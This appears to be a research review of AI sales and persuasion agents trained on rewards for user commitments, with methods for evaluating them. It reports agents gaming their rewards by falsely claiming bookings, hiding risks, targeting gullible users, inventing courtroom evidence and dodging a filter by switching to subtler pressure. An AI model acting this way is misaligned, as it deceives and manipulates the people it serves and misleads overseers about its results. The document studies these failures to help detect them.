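This resembles the case of a booking agent rewarded for each recorded appointment, except that here no appointment had been recorded. A vendor that counted calendar entries would catch the false report, but it might not catch an agent that talked people out of bookings it couldn't make, because those conversations would look like customers changing their minds.

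In another task, the reward came after the user's action but before its longer-term effects. Users asked whether they should try something harmful, such as smoking. If they went ahead, the simulation gave them a good experience at first, and they rated the agent's later messages more highly. The agent learned to leave out the risks, which made users much more likely to go ahead. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this setup is unrealistic, but it shows how a reward given after the action can still come too early if the harm appears later.

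#### Treating a few people differently

An agent can also learn to pressure only the users who respond to pressure. In a task resembling therapy, Williams and colleagues made a small share of the simulated users "gameable", meaning that they approved when the agent encouraged a harmful habit, and the rest disapproved. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the agent learned to recognize them from their background information and encourage their harmful habits, while giving everyone else sensible advice. The background often implied that the gameable users were gullible, but the agent could also learn to target them without that description.

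In theory, an agent rewarded for getting people to say yes will favor those who find it hard to refuse. Although these agents didn't choose whom they talked to, they were selective about whom they misled. The harm could barely change the average rate at which customers keep their commitments. For example, if pressure cut that rate from 80% to 20% among 2% of the customers who had said yes, the overall rate would fall only to 78.8%.

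#### Fixes that moved the problem

Williams and colleagues mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data, but this did little to reduce the harmful behavior, even when the examples made up 75% of the data. It did improve the agents' scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language, so a developer who relied on those tests could have thought the problem was solved.

They also had another model, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. This often helped. In the booking task, it stopped the agent from claiming success, but the agent learned to steer users away from booking. The filter caught an outright lie more easily than a discouraging remark about the weather. If a developer bans one pressure tactic without changing the reward, the agent will probably learn another.

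Later evidence from a chatbot in public use supports the concern about thumbs-up ratings, though the problems were milder. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) found that models predicting users' approval agreed well with its main measure of quality, but judged them unsuitable as a direct reward. Users often skipped the thumbs-up when the chatbot asked a clarifying question and gave it for the final answer, so the signal favored long answers over questions. Users also tended to give it at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common. *CharacterFlywheel* kept the approval models only as one of several scores for ranking possible replies. For an agent seeking commitments, the bias against clarifying questions matters most, because the agent would need those questions to find out that someone isn't ready.

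### Competing for simulated shoppers and voters

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) rewarded a choice, which is closer to a purchase than approval is. Their agents wrote one-paragraph sales pitches for electronics sold on Amazon and were told to stay true to the product description. For each product, the agent wrote two pitches, and 20 simulated customers, all played by GPT-4o-mini, chose which pitch to buy from.

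The simpler training method, *rejection fine-tuning*, keeps the pitch that most customers preferred and trains the agent to make such pitches more likely. The other method, *text feedback*, also trains the agent to predict what the customers thought of both pitches:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log P(\text{winning pitch})+\lambda\sum_{i=1}^{20}\log P(\text{customer } i\text{'s thoughts})\Big].$$

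Training makes this quantity as small as possible, and $\lambda$, which El and Zou set to 1, controls how much the customers' thoughts count.

El and Zou write in their summary that a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. Those figures come from different training runs, as the table shows. The sales column shows how often customers chose the trained agent's pitch over the untrained agent's, so 50% would mean no improvement.

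| Model and method | Chosen over untrained agent | Misleading pitches before | Misleading pitches after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Llama, text feedback | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 50.1% | 0.91% | 1.43% |
| Qwen, text feedback | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |

The 14.0% rise is the change from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three more misleading pitches among 1,024. El and Zou had a language model check the pitches three times, and in two checks the trained and untrained agents had the same rate. Qwen's pitches became misleading more often but hardly sold better, which makes it harder to argue that customers were rewarding deception.

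The evidence is stronger when the simulated customers are described only by age, sex, education, income and type of area. With text feedback, Llama's rate of misleading pitches to this audience rose from 2.44% to 3.58%, and it was higher in all three checks. Averaged over both models and both methods, the rate rose by 18% in relative terms. So there is probably an effect, but it is small in absolute terms and depends on the audience.

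El and Zou ran the same kind of contest for election candidates, with agents writing campaign statements from real biographies. Their summary reports a 4.9% gain in vote share alongside 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric, but these figures again come from different runs. In the run with the 4.9% gain, the share of statements with invented figures rose from 5.1% to 6.4%, and the share with populist language rose from 23.0% to 25.0%. With the second audience, invented figures didn't increase on average, but populist language did.

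People also preferred the trained agent's sales pitches. In 520 of 925 paired comparisons (56.2%), they picked the trained agent's pitch as the one more likely to make them buy, which is very close to the result with simulated customers. But all the comparisons came from 38 people, none of whom bought anything, so the study is better evidence of the pitches' appeal than of their effect on sales.

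These experiments could reveal little besides misleading claims. Each agent wrote a single message, so it could not repeat a request or wear anyone down. The simulated customers also had to buy one of the two products, so they could not refuse both.

### Persuading a reluctant juror

The reward in Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, depends directly on what the listener says. Their agent plays the prosecutor in historical trials from the Old Bailey, London's criminal court, and a language model plays a juror. After each of three arguments, the juror states a probability of voting to convict. The agent's reward is essentially

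$$R=\mu_3-\mu_0,$$

where $\mu_0$ is the juror's initial probability and $\mu_3$ the last one it states. (A small bonus covers correct formatting.) Like a person who says "I'll give $2", the juror states a position without having to act on it.

Training a 4-billion-parameter agent with a stubborn juror who started at 10% raised the average shift from 0.49 to 0.86. The agent also went from inventing about one piece of evidence per trial to more than six. Some of its language became coercive, such as "I urge you to update your belief". In effect, it was asking the juror to change the number that set its reward, much as an agent rewarded for each yes would be expected to ask for a yes directly.

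The agents invented evidence more often when they were trained against a juror who was harder to persuade. The 4-billion-parameter agent did so in 73% of trials after training against the neutral juror and in nearly all trials after training against the stubborn one. If this carried over to sales, agents would tell more falsehoods to customers who had more doubts.

Wei and colleagues also tested the trained agents on persuading a simulated buyer to attend a house viewing, the task in these experiments closest to seeking a commitment. The agents had trained only on courtroom trials, but they made more false claims about the house than before training. *IB-RL*'s larger telesales agent also made more false claims after reinforcement learning, so the problem isn't limited to courtrooms.

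Wei and colleagues found that logical arguments, an honest tactic, were associated with larger shifts in the juror's belief, as were misrepresentation and coercion. The reward did not distinguish between these tactics. One weakness of the study is that the same model played the juror and checked the arguments for misconduct, so the same errors could affect both.

As training went on, the agents became worse at recognizing that their inventions had no basis in the evidence, even when Wei and colleagues asked them outside the trial, so they may not have been lying in the ordinary sense. The shopping agents, by contrast, still had a fairly accurate idea of the facts. An honesty rule is easier to enforce on an agent that can tell when it is breaking the rule, and the two studies give conflicting evidence on whether training preserves that ability.

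### Keeping the early reward and adding rules

A developer may be able to keep an early reward if other parts of the training discourage dishonesty. Wei and colleagues got the best balance of persuasion and honesty by telling the agent which tactics were acceptable, showing it a few honest examples, and deducting reward for misconduct. Training the agent to detect fabrications did not reliably make its own arguments more honest.

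*Selling in the Wild* provides some evidence from real customers. Part of its agent's training compared sales messages sent at similar points in different conversations. It favored messages followed by a stated intention to buy, a booking or a sales lead over those followed by the customer stalling or leaving. This early reward is based partly on stated commitments. Another 34,000 training examples taught the agent not to invent discounts or product claims, and to hand customers to a human on request.

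On shopping and travel sites, customers returned 4.0% of orders when the agent was available and 4.1% when it wasn't. They cancelled 11.9% of bookings with the agent and 12.2% without it. The main revenue figure also subtracts refunds and cancellations up to 30 days after the trial. The early reward therefore didn't lead to a large increase in regretted purchases.

Those honesty examples reduced the agent's sales skill only slightly. A version trained without them scored 7.13 out of 10 on a simulated sales test, compared with 7.01 for the version that went live. But the version trained without them never talked to real customers, so the trial can't show how much harm the examples prevented. Software also checked prices and discounts before customers saw them. The trial included no agent trained only on completed purchases, so it can't show whether a later reward would have worked better.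 The study's author, Benjamin Tannenbaum, runs the company that sells the agent.

### What simulated users get wrong

Most of these agents learned from simulated people. This matters most for how much they pressure people, because an agent can learn that pressure backfires only if someone in its training gets annoyed and leaves.

*Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* measured how well language models reproduce this. It used 2,790 real conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of which ended in a payment. The customers were parents looking for partners for their adult children. At several points in a conversation, the researcher, Liang Chen, gave a simulator everything said so far and asked it for the customer's next message. Another model then classified the real and simulated messages.

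The simulator did well on people who went on to pay. Among those who didn't, 25.1% of the real messages expressed resistance, compared with 13.5% of the simulated ones. The share of messages that suggested the person was considering the purchase was 21.9% for the real ones and 40.1% for the simulated ones. Where one real parent wrote "Busy", for example, the simulated parent asked how much it cost.

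The gap was widest after sales pitches. Real customers were considering the purchase in 45% of their next messages, and simulated customers in 75%. When the agent pushed to close the deal, 18.9% of real customers resisted, compared with 10.7% of simulated ones. An agent trained on these simulated customers would therefore learn that pitching and pushing work better than they do with real ones.

However, the simulator produced no more false decisions to buy: among non-buyers, 4.3% of messages sounded like a decision to buy in both cases. An agent rewarded for signs of interest would benefit immediately from the simulator's polite replies. An agent rewarded only for a firm yes might benefit less, although it can ask again if the customer stays in the conversation. Chen tested only the next message, so the study can't settle this.

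Telling the simulator that it could be uninterested or impatient corrected its average level of resistance but not the underlying error. It became more resistant whoever it was playing, including people who in reality went on to pay. A developer who checked only that average would have concluded that the simulator was now realistic.

The training experiments differed in how much they allowed simulated users to refuse. Liang and colleagues' shoppers could leave without buying, and in all ten scenarios where the researchers compared their simulated shopper with real people, its preferences matched the majority's. El and Zou's customers had no way to leave. Williams and colleagues used the same small model, Llama 3, for the agent and most of the users, so the agent may learn to get favorable responses from a copy of itself.

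Most of the trained agents were also small, with 4 to 14 billion parameters. A more capable agent might find honest arguments that a small one can't, or might get better at choosing whom to mislead. Williams and colleagues found harmful behavior in models with up to 27 billion parameters, so it isn't confined to the smallest models. Their training was unstable when they tried to reward conversations of up to ten turns. Their main results come from conversations of one or two turns, which are too short for an agent to learn to wear people down over a long call.

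These limits make it risky to predict how an agent would behave if it learned from real customers, who might respond worse to pressure than simulated customers do. The limits matter less for judging how developers train agents today, because many developers also train with simulated customers, and their agents would carry the habits they learned into their first real calls.

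## What happened when AI agents asked real people to commit

The training experiments didn't test whether people keep promises they make to an AI agent. A Chinese online lender logged both what late borrowers promised on the phone and when they paid. In *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) used these records to compare the lender's AI callers with its human ones.

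The AI callers were scripted systems from 2021 and 2022. They sorted each borrower's reply into one of seven categories, such as agreeing to pay or wanting more time, and gave a matching response in an easily recognizable synthetic voice. Today's agents hold much freer conversations, so the results are a poor guide to how persuasive AI is now.

### Promising to pay a late bill

The lender set aside a random tenth of its larger cases, those in which the borrower was late for the second time and still owed more than 300 yuan (about $42). AI called a randomly chosen half of these borrowers on days 2 to 5 after the due date, and humans called them after that. Only humans called the other half. The 147,424 cases had an average overdue payment of about 1,500 yuan. Both the AI and the human callers tried to get borrowers to promise to pay. The AI first asked borrowers to pay within two hours and,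 if they hesitated, by the end of the day.

The table covers the first call that each borrower answered on day 2. A partial payment counts as paying.

| | AI caller | Human caller |
|---|---|---|
| Promised to pay | 44% | 65% |
| Paid the same day, among those who promised | 34% | 54% |
| Paid the same day, among those who didn't | 22% | 28% |
| Promised and paid the same day, per 100 borrowers | 15 | 35 |
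| Paid the same day, per 100 borrowers | 27 | 45 |

Borrowers were 21 percentage points less likely to promise payment to an AI caller than to a human, and those who promised a human were 20 points more likely to have paid by the end of the day than those who promised an AI. Over the first five days, the lender collected 39% of the overdue money owed by borrowers whom AI called and 51% of that owed by the rest.

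Counting promises would have correctly ranked human callers above AI callers, which supports using promises as an early measure, but it would have hidden much of the difference between them. About half of the gap in same-day payment arose because people who had promised an AI paid less often than people who had promised a human, and only about a third arose because AI callers got fewer promises. By Prentice's criterion, a promise was not a valid surrogate for payment here, because the chance that someone who promised would pay depended on who had obtained the promise.

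### What counted as a promise

The lender counted a promise to the AI only if the borrower agreed to pay that day, but counted a promise to a human caller if the borrower agreed to pay by the end of the next day. Some of the 21-point gap may come from people who told a human they would pay the next day. But those people would also lower the same-day payment rate among borrowers who made promises to humans, and that rate was still much higher than the AI's. So the extra promises can't all have come from people who planned to wait.

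The AI also logged some promises that borrowers hadn't made. A research assistant read 100 calls with a logged promise and found an actual promise in only 84. If the mislabeled borrowers paid about as often as people who promised nothing, the true same-day payment rate among people who promised an AI was about 37%, still far below 54%.

The transcripts show how weak an agreement could be. One borrower said they had no money and couldn't pay, then answered another request with "Uh-huh". The AI then mentioned "the agreed time". Another borrower offered to pay when their salary arrived on the 15th, which gave the AI a date and a reason to believe the commitment. The AI replied that the lender couldn't wait until payday and suggested asking family and friends for money.

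### What a promise was worth to the caller

Human callers earned performance pay on the money they collected, but logging a borrower's promise to pay gave them more time to collect it. The lender normally moved an unpaid case to a different caller each day. A caller who logged a promise kept the case until the end of the next day and got the credit if the borrower paid by then.

This gave callers a reason to log promises that nobody had made. The lender used software to look for false labels, had human examiners check the results, and deducted 300 yuan for each false label from the caller's salary, which averaged around 5,000 yuan a month. Choi and colleagues estimate that performance pay at this stage came to about 0.5% of the money collected, so a typical overdue payment would earn the caller about 8 yuan. Each deduction therefore equaled the performance pay from nearly 40 such payments.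 Even if the checks caught only one false label in 20, a caller would have lost more than they gained, on average, by lying.

The fine applied to invented promises, not broken ones, so callers had no reason to avoid borrowers who might struggle to pay. The fine probably also made human callers stricter than the AI about which promises they logged, which would raise the share of their logged promises that borrowers kept.

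The human callers' pay depended on repayment, and the AI caller followed a script, so neither had the incentive of an agent rewarded for each promise. The study is evidence about how reliably people keep promises made to a machine, but not about what an agent learns when developers reward it for getting promises.

### Whether promising moved anyone to pay

Among borrowers who spoke to a human, those who promised to pay were 25 percentage points more likely to pay that day than those who didn't. The difference was 13 points among those who spoke to an AI. Neither figure measures the effect of promising, because the lender randomized only whether a human or an AI made the call. Borrowers chose whether to promise, and those who already meant to pay had more reason to do so.

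The smaller figure for AI may mean that a promise to a machine feels less binding, as Choi and colleagues suggest. Or human callers may have been better at persuading people both to promise and to pay. Humans also followed up on promises sooner, typically calling back after about an hour and a half, while the AI took more than three and a half hours. The AI's slower follow-up probably explains little of the gap, because human callers who followed up faster didn't collect significantly more.

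The lender also randomly divided cases between the versions of its AI software in use at the time, which provides another check. The May 2021 version logged about 9 more promises per hundred answered calls than the oldest version but collected no more money. The September 2021 version logged about 11 more than the oldest and collected 3 percentage points more of the overdue money by day 5. The January 2022 version logged about 8 fewer than the September version, with no significant drop in collections.

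These comparisons could have missed a small effect. Even if every promise to an AI raised the chance of payment by the full 13 points, 9 more promises per hundred calls would produce only about one more payment. The number of logged promises may also have changed even if borrowers said the same things, because the upgrades mainly improved speech recognition and the same software decided what counted as a promise. A developer who rewarded logged promises might choose a new version only because it recognized "yes" more often.

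### A year later

Most of the gap closed after humans took over on day 6. By day 30, borrowers who had first heard from AI had repaid 0.8 percentage points less of the overdue amount than the others. A year later, the gap was still 0.7 points.

These borrowers were also more likely to miss later payments. Of those who had first heard from AI, 62.7% missed the next monthly payment, compared with 60.4% of those called only by humans. The difference was still 1.3 percentage points at the twelfth payment.

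A weak first call doesn't always have lasting effects. Borrowers whose first call came on a weekend, or from an inexperienced human, also paid less at first but caught up within days. Choi and colleagues take this as a sign that contact with an AI itself does some damage. They acknowledge that even the weaker human calls worked much better than the AI's, so a human as ineffective as the AI might have done the same harm.

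How bad the AI looks therefore depends on when repayment is measured. Five days after the due date, the AI appeared to have lost the lender 12% of the overdue money, but most of that money was only late. However, a measure that tracked only the first bill would have missed the effect on later bills, no matter how long it ran.

A measure based on repayment also counts repayments made under pressure. When they signed up, borrowers each named two "emergency contacts", typically parents and colleagues, who had no legal duty to pay. The AI sometimes warned borrowers that the lender might contact these people. By day 4, the share of calls that went to emergency contacts was 19 percentage points higher for human callers than for the AI.

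In April 2022 the lender stopped all calls to borrowers' parents and colleagues before day 5. The AI's shortfall over the first four days then fell from 13.3 points to 9.4, which suggests the calls had brought in money, though other things may have changed at the same time. The records don't show how paying affected the borrowers, such as whether they went without something or borrowed from relatives.

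### Newer agents, donations and petitions

More recent AI systems can be very good at getting people to act. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared Claude Opus 4.6 with 18 professional canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for Save the Children. After a text chat, people could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a chat about an unrelated subject, talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and talking to a canvasser raised it by 7.

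This experiment measured how much people gave from money they could otherwise keep, rather than what they promised to give. The share of people who gave anything was 6 percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers, and the average gift among donors was 13 pence higher. Counting only how many people agreed to give would have missed the larger gifts, which accounted for part of the AI's lead.

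When the researchers gave people another £1 bonus about four and a half months later, they could no longer detect any effect of the earlier conversation on giving, whether it had been with the AI or a canvasser.

The AI beat professional humans here and lost to them in debt collection, but the tasks have little in common. Giving up part of a £1 bonus is much easier than paying an overdue bill. The borrowers could also hear that they were talking to a machine, but nobody told the donors whether their partner was human. Either difference could matter as much as the improvement in AI.

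#### Asking for a pledge before a signature

In the second experiment of *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), AI agents tried to get people to sign real petitions on subjects such as child poverty and facial recognition, each using one of eight strategies. Agents using "commitment escalation" led the person from shared values to a stated intention and then to an explicit pledge, an approach related to the foot-in-the-door technique. People counted as signing only if they opened a separate web page, entered their name and email address, and submitted the form.

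Commitment escalation, in which agents asked people for pledges, raised the signing rate by 20.6 percentage points compared with an unrelated chat. Helping people plan when and how they would act raised it by 21.2 points, and the increases for all eight strategies ranged from 16.2 to 23.7 points. Asking for pledges therefore had no clear advantage over the other ways of persuading people to sign. The experiment didn't isolate the effect of the pledges, because the agents also argued for the petition. The main paper doesn't report how many people who pledged then signed.

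The strategies that most increased people's stated support for a petition were not reliably the ones that got them to sign it. Of the eight strategies, giving facts about the issue was among the best at raising support but the worst at producing signatures. Effects on support and on signing were not significantly correlated across the strategies, or across 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment. With so few data points, the researchers could have missed a moderate correlation. Support is also an attitude and not a promise, so a pledge might predict signing better.

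### Changing what people say they would choose

Other experiments measure only what people say. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 people hypothetical decisions about either purchases or emotional problems, such as a conflict with a friend. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. People rated the options, talked with an agent built on GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and then rated them again.

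One version of the agent tried to help the person, and another had a hidden objective. The second version's instructions offered 100 points for steering the person to a particular harmful option, 50 for another harmful option and none for the good one. The researchers didn't train the agent on these points.

In the purchase decisions, people switched to a harmful option in 61.4% of cases after talking to the manipulative agent and in 28.3% after talking to the helpful one. (The paper's abstract gives 62.3% and 35.8%.) In the emotional decisions, the figures were 42.3% and 12.8%. Manipulative agents given a list of established psychological tactics were no more effective than those given only an objective.

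Nobody in the study bought anything or acted on the advice. One of the harmful options had a low initial price but recurring fees that would eventually exceed the shopper's budget, and some people who came to prefer it might have backed out before paying. The results therefore show that an agent can get people to state a preference against their interests, but not how often they would act on it. People rarely noticed a problem, though, and 87% of those making purchase decisions described the basic manipulative agent as helpful.

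### When ending the call earns more

A reward for getting a yes can also favor giving up early. In *Learning When to Quit in Sales Conversations*, Manzoor, Ascarza and Netzer (2025) built an AI system that follows a human seller's call without speaking and decides whether to end it. They used 11,627 calls in which a European telecommunications firm had tried to sell electricity contracts. Of these, 5.5% ended in a sale, and the failed calls took up 82% of the time spent on calls.

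They scored each sale as 1 and subtracted what the time spent on the call would have earned, on average, on new calls. Since they knew how each past call had ended, they could work out that the seller should have quit the failed calls at the first opportunity and never quit the successful ones. They then trained GPT-4.1 to predict from the transcript so far whether the seller should quit or continue.

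When the system could end calls after 60 or 90 seconds, it kept 128 of the 132 sales in the test data and cut calling time by 36%. If the sellers used the saved time for new calls, they would make an estimated 33% more sales. Also letting the system end calls after 30 seconds raised the estimate to 37% but lost 22 of the original 132 sales. On a different campaign six months later, the estimated gains were only 10% and 16%.

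Manzoor and colleagues calculated these gains from past calls, so nobody has yet ended a real call on the system's advice. They also count a sale when the customer confirms the contract, which is a recorded commitment. Customers can usually withdraw it during the cooling-off period, so some of the extra sales might not last.

The result still qualifies the prediction that an agent rewarded for each yes will keep asking. When time spent with a reluctant customer could go to someone else, the same reward favors leaving that customer alone. The human sellers tended to stay on the line until the customer said "no me interesa" ("I'm not interested"), but customers said this in the first minute of only 7.4% of failed calls.

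An AI agent that talks to customers itself has less incentive to stop, because it can hold many calls at once. A year after a missed payment, the Chinese lender's AI was still calling people with small unpaid debts almost twice a day. To give such an agent an incentive to stop, developers would have to add a penalty to its reward for taking up the customer's time.

### Whether promises to AI agents bind people

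People may find it easier to break a promise to an AI than one to a person. According to *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026), people often cooperate less with a partner they know is artificial and feel less guilty about exploiting one, and Charness and Dufwenberg think guilt is what makes people keep their word. But a patient who tells a clinic's agent "I'll be there" may think of it as a promise to the clinic, or to a doctor they like.

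Whether people know they are talking to an AI may also matter. Choi and colleagues describe a 2019 experiment by Xueming Luo and others in which AI callers sold loan renewals as well as proficient human sellers did. When the AI disclosed at the start that it was an AI, its success rate fell by 80%. This separates the effect of people's beliefs about the caller from the effect of the caller's skill, but the experiment measured whether people accepted an offer, not whether they kept a promise.

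Many current agents sound far more human than the lender's did, so some people may think they are promising something to a person. Choi and colleagues also suggest that people may instead come to assume every caller is an AI and cooperate less with human callers too.

None of these experiments shows whether making a promise to a current AI agent makes people more likely to do what they promised. To find out, researchers would need to randomly vary whether the agent asks for a promise and whether people believe it is human, keep the rest of the conversation the same, and check later who acted.

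Such an experiment would not need to be large. If promising explained all of the differences in the debt study, asking for a promise would raise same-day payment by about 16 percentage points when people thought the caller was human and by about 6 when they thought it was an AI. Researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting the gap between those two effects with roughly 600 answered calls in each of the four groups. If promising explains only part of the differences, they would need more calls. The lender handled over 22 million late payments in less than two years, so a company of that size could make enough calls in a day.

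## How evaluators can detect an agent that presses for premature commitments

A clinic can find out whether its agent rushes patients by reading how the agent got each patient to agree, following up with the patients, and checking whether the agent behaves differently when it is rewarded for something other than bookings. The bookings alone don't show whether patients were rushed.

### What to count in the transcripts

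Transcripts are the place to start because they are available immediately and can also come from simulated patients. These five measures cover most of the habits that theory predicts.

| Measure | What to count | When a bad score is innocent |
|---|---|---|
| Turn of the first request | The agent's turns before it first asks for the commitment | The patient opened by asking to book |
| Requests after a refusal | How often the agent asks again after a clear no | The patient invited another offer |
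| Costs disclosed before the yes | The share of listed costs that the agent states before the patient agrees | The patient already knew them |
| Questions left unanswered | The patient's questions that still have no direct answer when they agree | The agent didn't know and said so |
| Vague replies logged as agreement | Logged commitments in which a reader finds no clear yes | The patient confirmed later in writing |

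Before reading any transcripts, evaluators should list what the commitment would require of the user. For a dental checkup, the list might include the price, the fee for missing the appointment and how long it takes. Without this list, evaluators can't conclude much from how early the agent first asks for a commitment, since an agent that states all three and then asks on its second turn has done nothing wrong. Evaluators should also count requests in conversations that end without a commitment, because an agent that asks six times and is refused each time is still pressing.

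A developer may already have the data for some of these counts. The software that plays the customer in *IB-RL* logs when the agent makes a request after a refusal, pushes for the WeChat contact instead of answering a question, or repeats the same push for three or more turns without saying anything new. A developer could add up these events for each call. The test's separate deception check wouldn't provide these counts, because its instructions tell the checking model to ignore repeated pushes.

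#### Checking the log against human readers

The last measure in the table needs people to read conversations without knowing what the agent recorded. *IB-RL* is a good example to follow. Two trained annotators each read 200 calls and judged whether the customer's words showed consent to adding the contact. They didn't know which agent had made the call or whether the software had recorded a success.

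The annotators agreed on 88% of the calls. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, so the researchers also report Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Each annotator saw consent in just under half of the calls, so chance alone would make them agree about 50% of the time:

$$\kappa=\frac{0.88-0.50}{1-0.50}=0.76.$$

Both annotators saw consent in 80 of the 91 calls that the software had recorded as successes, and neither saw it in 2. They disagreed about the other 9. The log was therefore fairly accurate, probably more so than the Chinese lender's record of promises.

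However, the annotators judged only whether the customer had agreed, so a customer who gave in on the sixth request and added the contact would count as consenting. To look for premature commitments, evaluators could also ask the annotators which of the listed costs the customer knew about when agreeing, and whether the customer had already said no.

### Following up with the people who agreed

The most direct test for premature commitments is to give people the facts and some time, then see who withdraws. For example, a clinic whose agent books appointments by phone could send this message a day after the call: "You're booked for Thursday at five. It costs $90, or $40 if you miss it without telling us. Reply KEEP or CANCEL. Either is fine." The message should come from the clinic's staff rather than the agent, since people seem to feel obliged to whoever asked them to commit.

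Only a random half of the patients should get this message. It reminds patients as well as giving them a chance to withdraw, so it could change how many turn up. The clinic can then measure withdrawals in the half that got the message and the keep rate in the half that didn't. It should count patients who don't reply separately, because silence could mean they are content or they never read the message.

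An agent can press people for premature commitments and still have a low withdrawal rate, since people may feel bound by what they said, as the students in the low-ball experiment perhaps did. Evaluators therefore also need to ask about regret after the appointment, with a question such as "Knowing what you know now, would you make the same decision?" They should ask both the people who kept their commitments, some of whom may wish they hadn't, and those who refused. If many of those who refused wish they had booked, the agent may be too cautious about seeking commitments.

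The evaluator can also test recall by asking patients the next day what they agreed to, when it is and what it costs, then comparing their answers with the transcript. This has to happen before the exit message, which contains the answers. People forget for many reasons, so the result is mainly useful for comparing agents.

Evaluators should ask users open questions. Carroll and colleagues warn that asking people whether a system influenced them in a particular way can itself lead them to say yes, so "Did the agent pressure you?" is a poor question. "Were you happy with the service?" is also poor, because most people in Sabour and colleagues' study of purchase decisions called even the manipulative agents helpful. Without being prompted, 13% of those who talked to the basic manipulative agent and 29% of those who talked to the one with a list of tactics mentioned signs of a hidden motive,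 compared with none of those who talked to the neutral agent. Such comments are worth reading, but most people who talked to a manipulative agent made none.

### Why the keep rate needs a second number

The table compares four agents at a clinic that gives each of them 100 patients to call.

| Agent | Commitments | Keep rate | Kept commitments per 100 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| The current agent | 50 | 60% | 30 |
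| Asks only patients who sound sure | 20 | 90% | 18 |
| Wins over more reluctant patients | 80 | 45% | 36 |
| Wins over some and puts others off | 60 | 45% | 27 |

The agent that asks only patients who sound sure has the highest keep rate of the four but brings in the fewest patients. The last two agents have the same keep rate, but one brings in six more patients than the current agent and the other brings in three fewer. Evaluators can tell these two apart by dividing kept commitments by the number of people approached.

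This works only if the clinic decides who counts as approached. It should assign patients to agents at random and divide by the number of patients on the list. If the agent can drop people from the count by not asking them, it can raise this number the same way it can raise the keep rate.

Neither number measures whether patients were glad they agreed. The third agent's patients kept 36 appointments and broke 44, and some of those who came may have done so only because they felt they had to. The clinic needs data on withdrawals and regret to judge whether that agent is persuasive or pushy.

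### How many commitments to collect

Suppose the clinic wants to tell a keep rate of 60% from one of 45%. It will accept a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The number of commitments it needs from each agent is

$$n=\frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)}+0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2},$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two keep rates and $\bar p$ is their average. The 1.96 comes from the 5% two-sided test and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With $p_1=0.60$, $p_2=0.45$ and $\bar p=0.525$,

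$$n=\frac{(1.96\times0.706+0.84\times0.698)^2}{0.15^2}\approx173.$$

Each agent needs 173 commitments, so if half of the patients agree, the clinic has to call 346 people per agent. It also has to wait until the last appointment has passed. Detecting a smaller difference, such as 60% versus 55%, would take about 1,530 commitments for each agent.

Detecting a change in kept commitments per person approached usually takes a larger sample, because good and bad effects partly cancel out. In the table, the current agent brings in 30 patients per hundred and the previous one 27. Detecting that difference would take about 3,550 patients for each agent. A small clinic could therefore detect that its keep rate had fallen but not whether it was losing patients.

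Evaluators should also choose one or two main measures in advance. If they test ten independent measures at the 5% level, identical agents have a 40% chance of appearing to differ on at least one. Evaluators also shouldn't treat repeated conversations with the same person as independent evidence. The statistical tests in *IB-RL*, for instance, account for the relation between calls to the same simulated customer.

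### Changing what counts

The measures so far can show that an agent presses people, but not that its reward is the cause. The agent might have learned the habit from old sales transcripts. To find out, a developer can train two copies of the same model on the same kinds of conversation, rewarding one for each commitment and the other for each commitment that people keep. The developer then assigns people to the two agents at random and compares the agents on all the measures. Two training runs can turn out differently even with the same reward, so the developer should train several copies with each reward.

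A version of this test can also be run without training. The developer tells the model in its instructions that the clinic counts only bookings in some runs and only patients who attend in others, and keeps everything else the same. If the model asks for a booking earlier and mentions fewer costs when only bookings count, it is adjusting its behavior to the measure. Carroll and colleagues discuss a similar way to look for intent in an AI system, by changing how its actions affect the world and checking whether its behavior adapts.

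Testing a model by instructing it to meet booking targets can mislead in both directions. The model may press users only because it is imitating pushy salespeople in its training data. A model that doesn't change its behavior when given the instruction could still learn to press people over thousands of rewarded conversations. The test is therefore useful for a first look at a model, but it can't replace checking the trained agent.

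### People who find it hard to refuse

An average can hide an agent that presses only a few people, as the gameable-user experiments showed. If 2% of patients are unusually easy to pressure, a sample of 173 commitments will include only three or four from those patients. With ordinary sampling, evaluators would need about 8,650 commitments to get 173 from that group.

Simulated users make this easier because the evaluator can create as many of each kind as needed. Williams and colleagues created some users who are gullible or overdependent and others who are independent. An evaluator could give both kinds the same appointment to book and the same objections, then compare the transcript measures. An agent that discloses the price to 95% of the independent users but 60% of the dependent ones is treating them differently, even if its overall figures look fine. The 500 customers in *IB-RL* would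 also allow this comparison, since they include 100 passive customers, who answer the agent's questions but rarely volunteer anything, and 100 skeptical ones.

Human studies have trouble covering vulnerable people, for good reason. Sabour and colleagues excluded people whose health conditions could make them vulnerable to distress. Even among those who took part, people with lower self-esteem switched to harmful purchases more often. The people researchers most need to protect may also be the most affected by pressure, so a reassuring result from healthy volunteers may not apply to them.

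### What existing evaluations score

Researchers have built many tests of persuasion, manipulation and *dark patterns*, which are designs that steer users into choices they didn't intend. These tests differ in whether they score the agent's tactics, the other party's words or the other party's actions.

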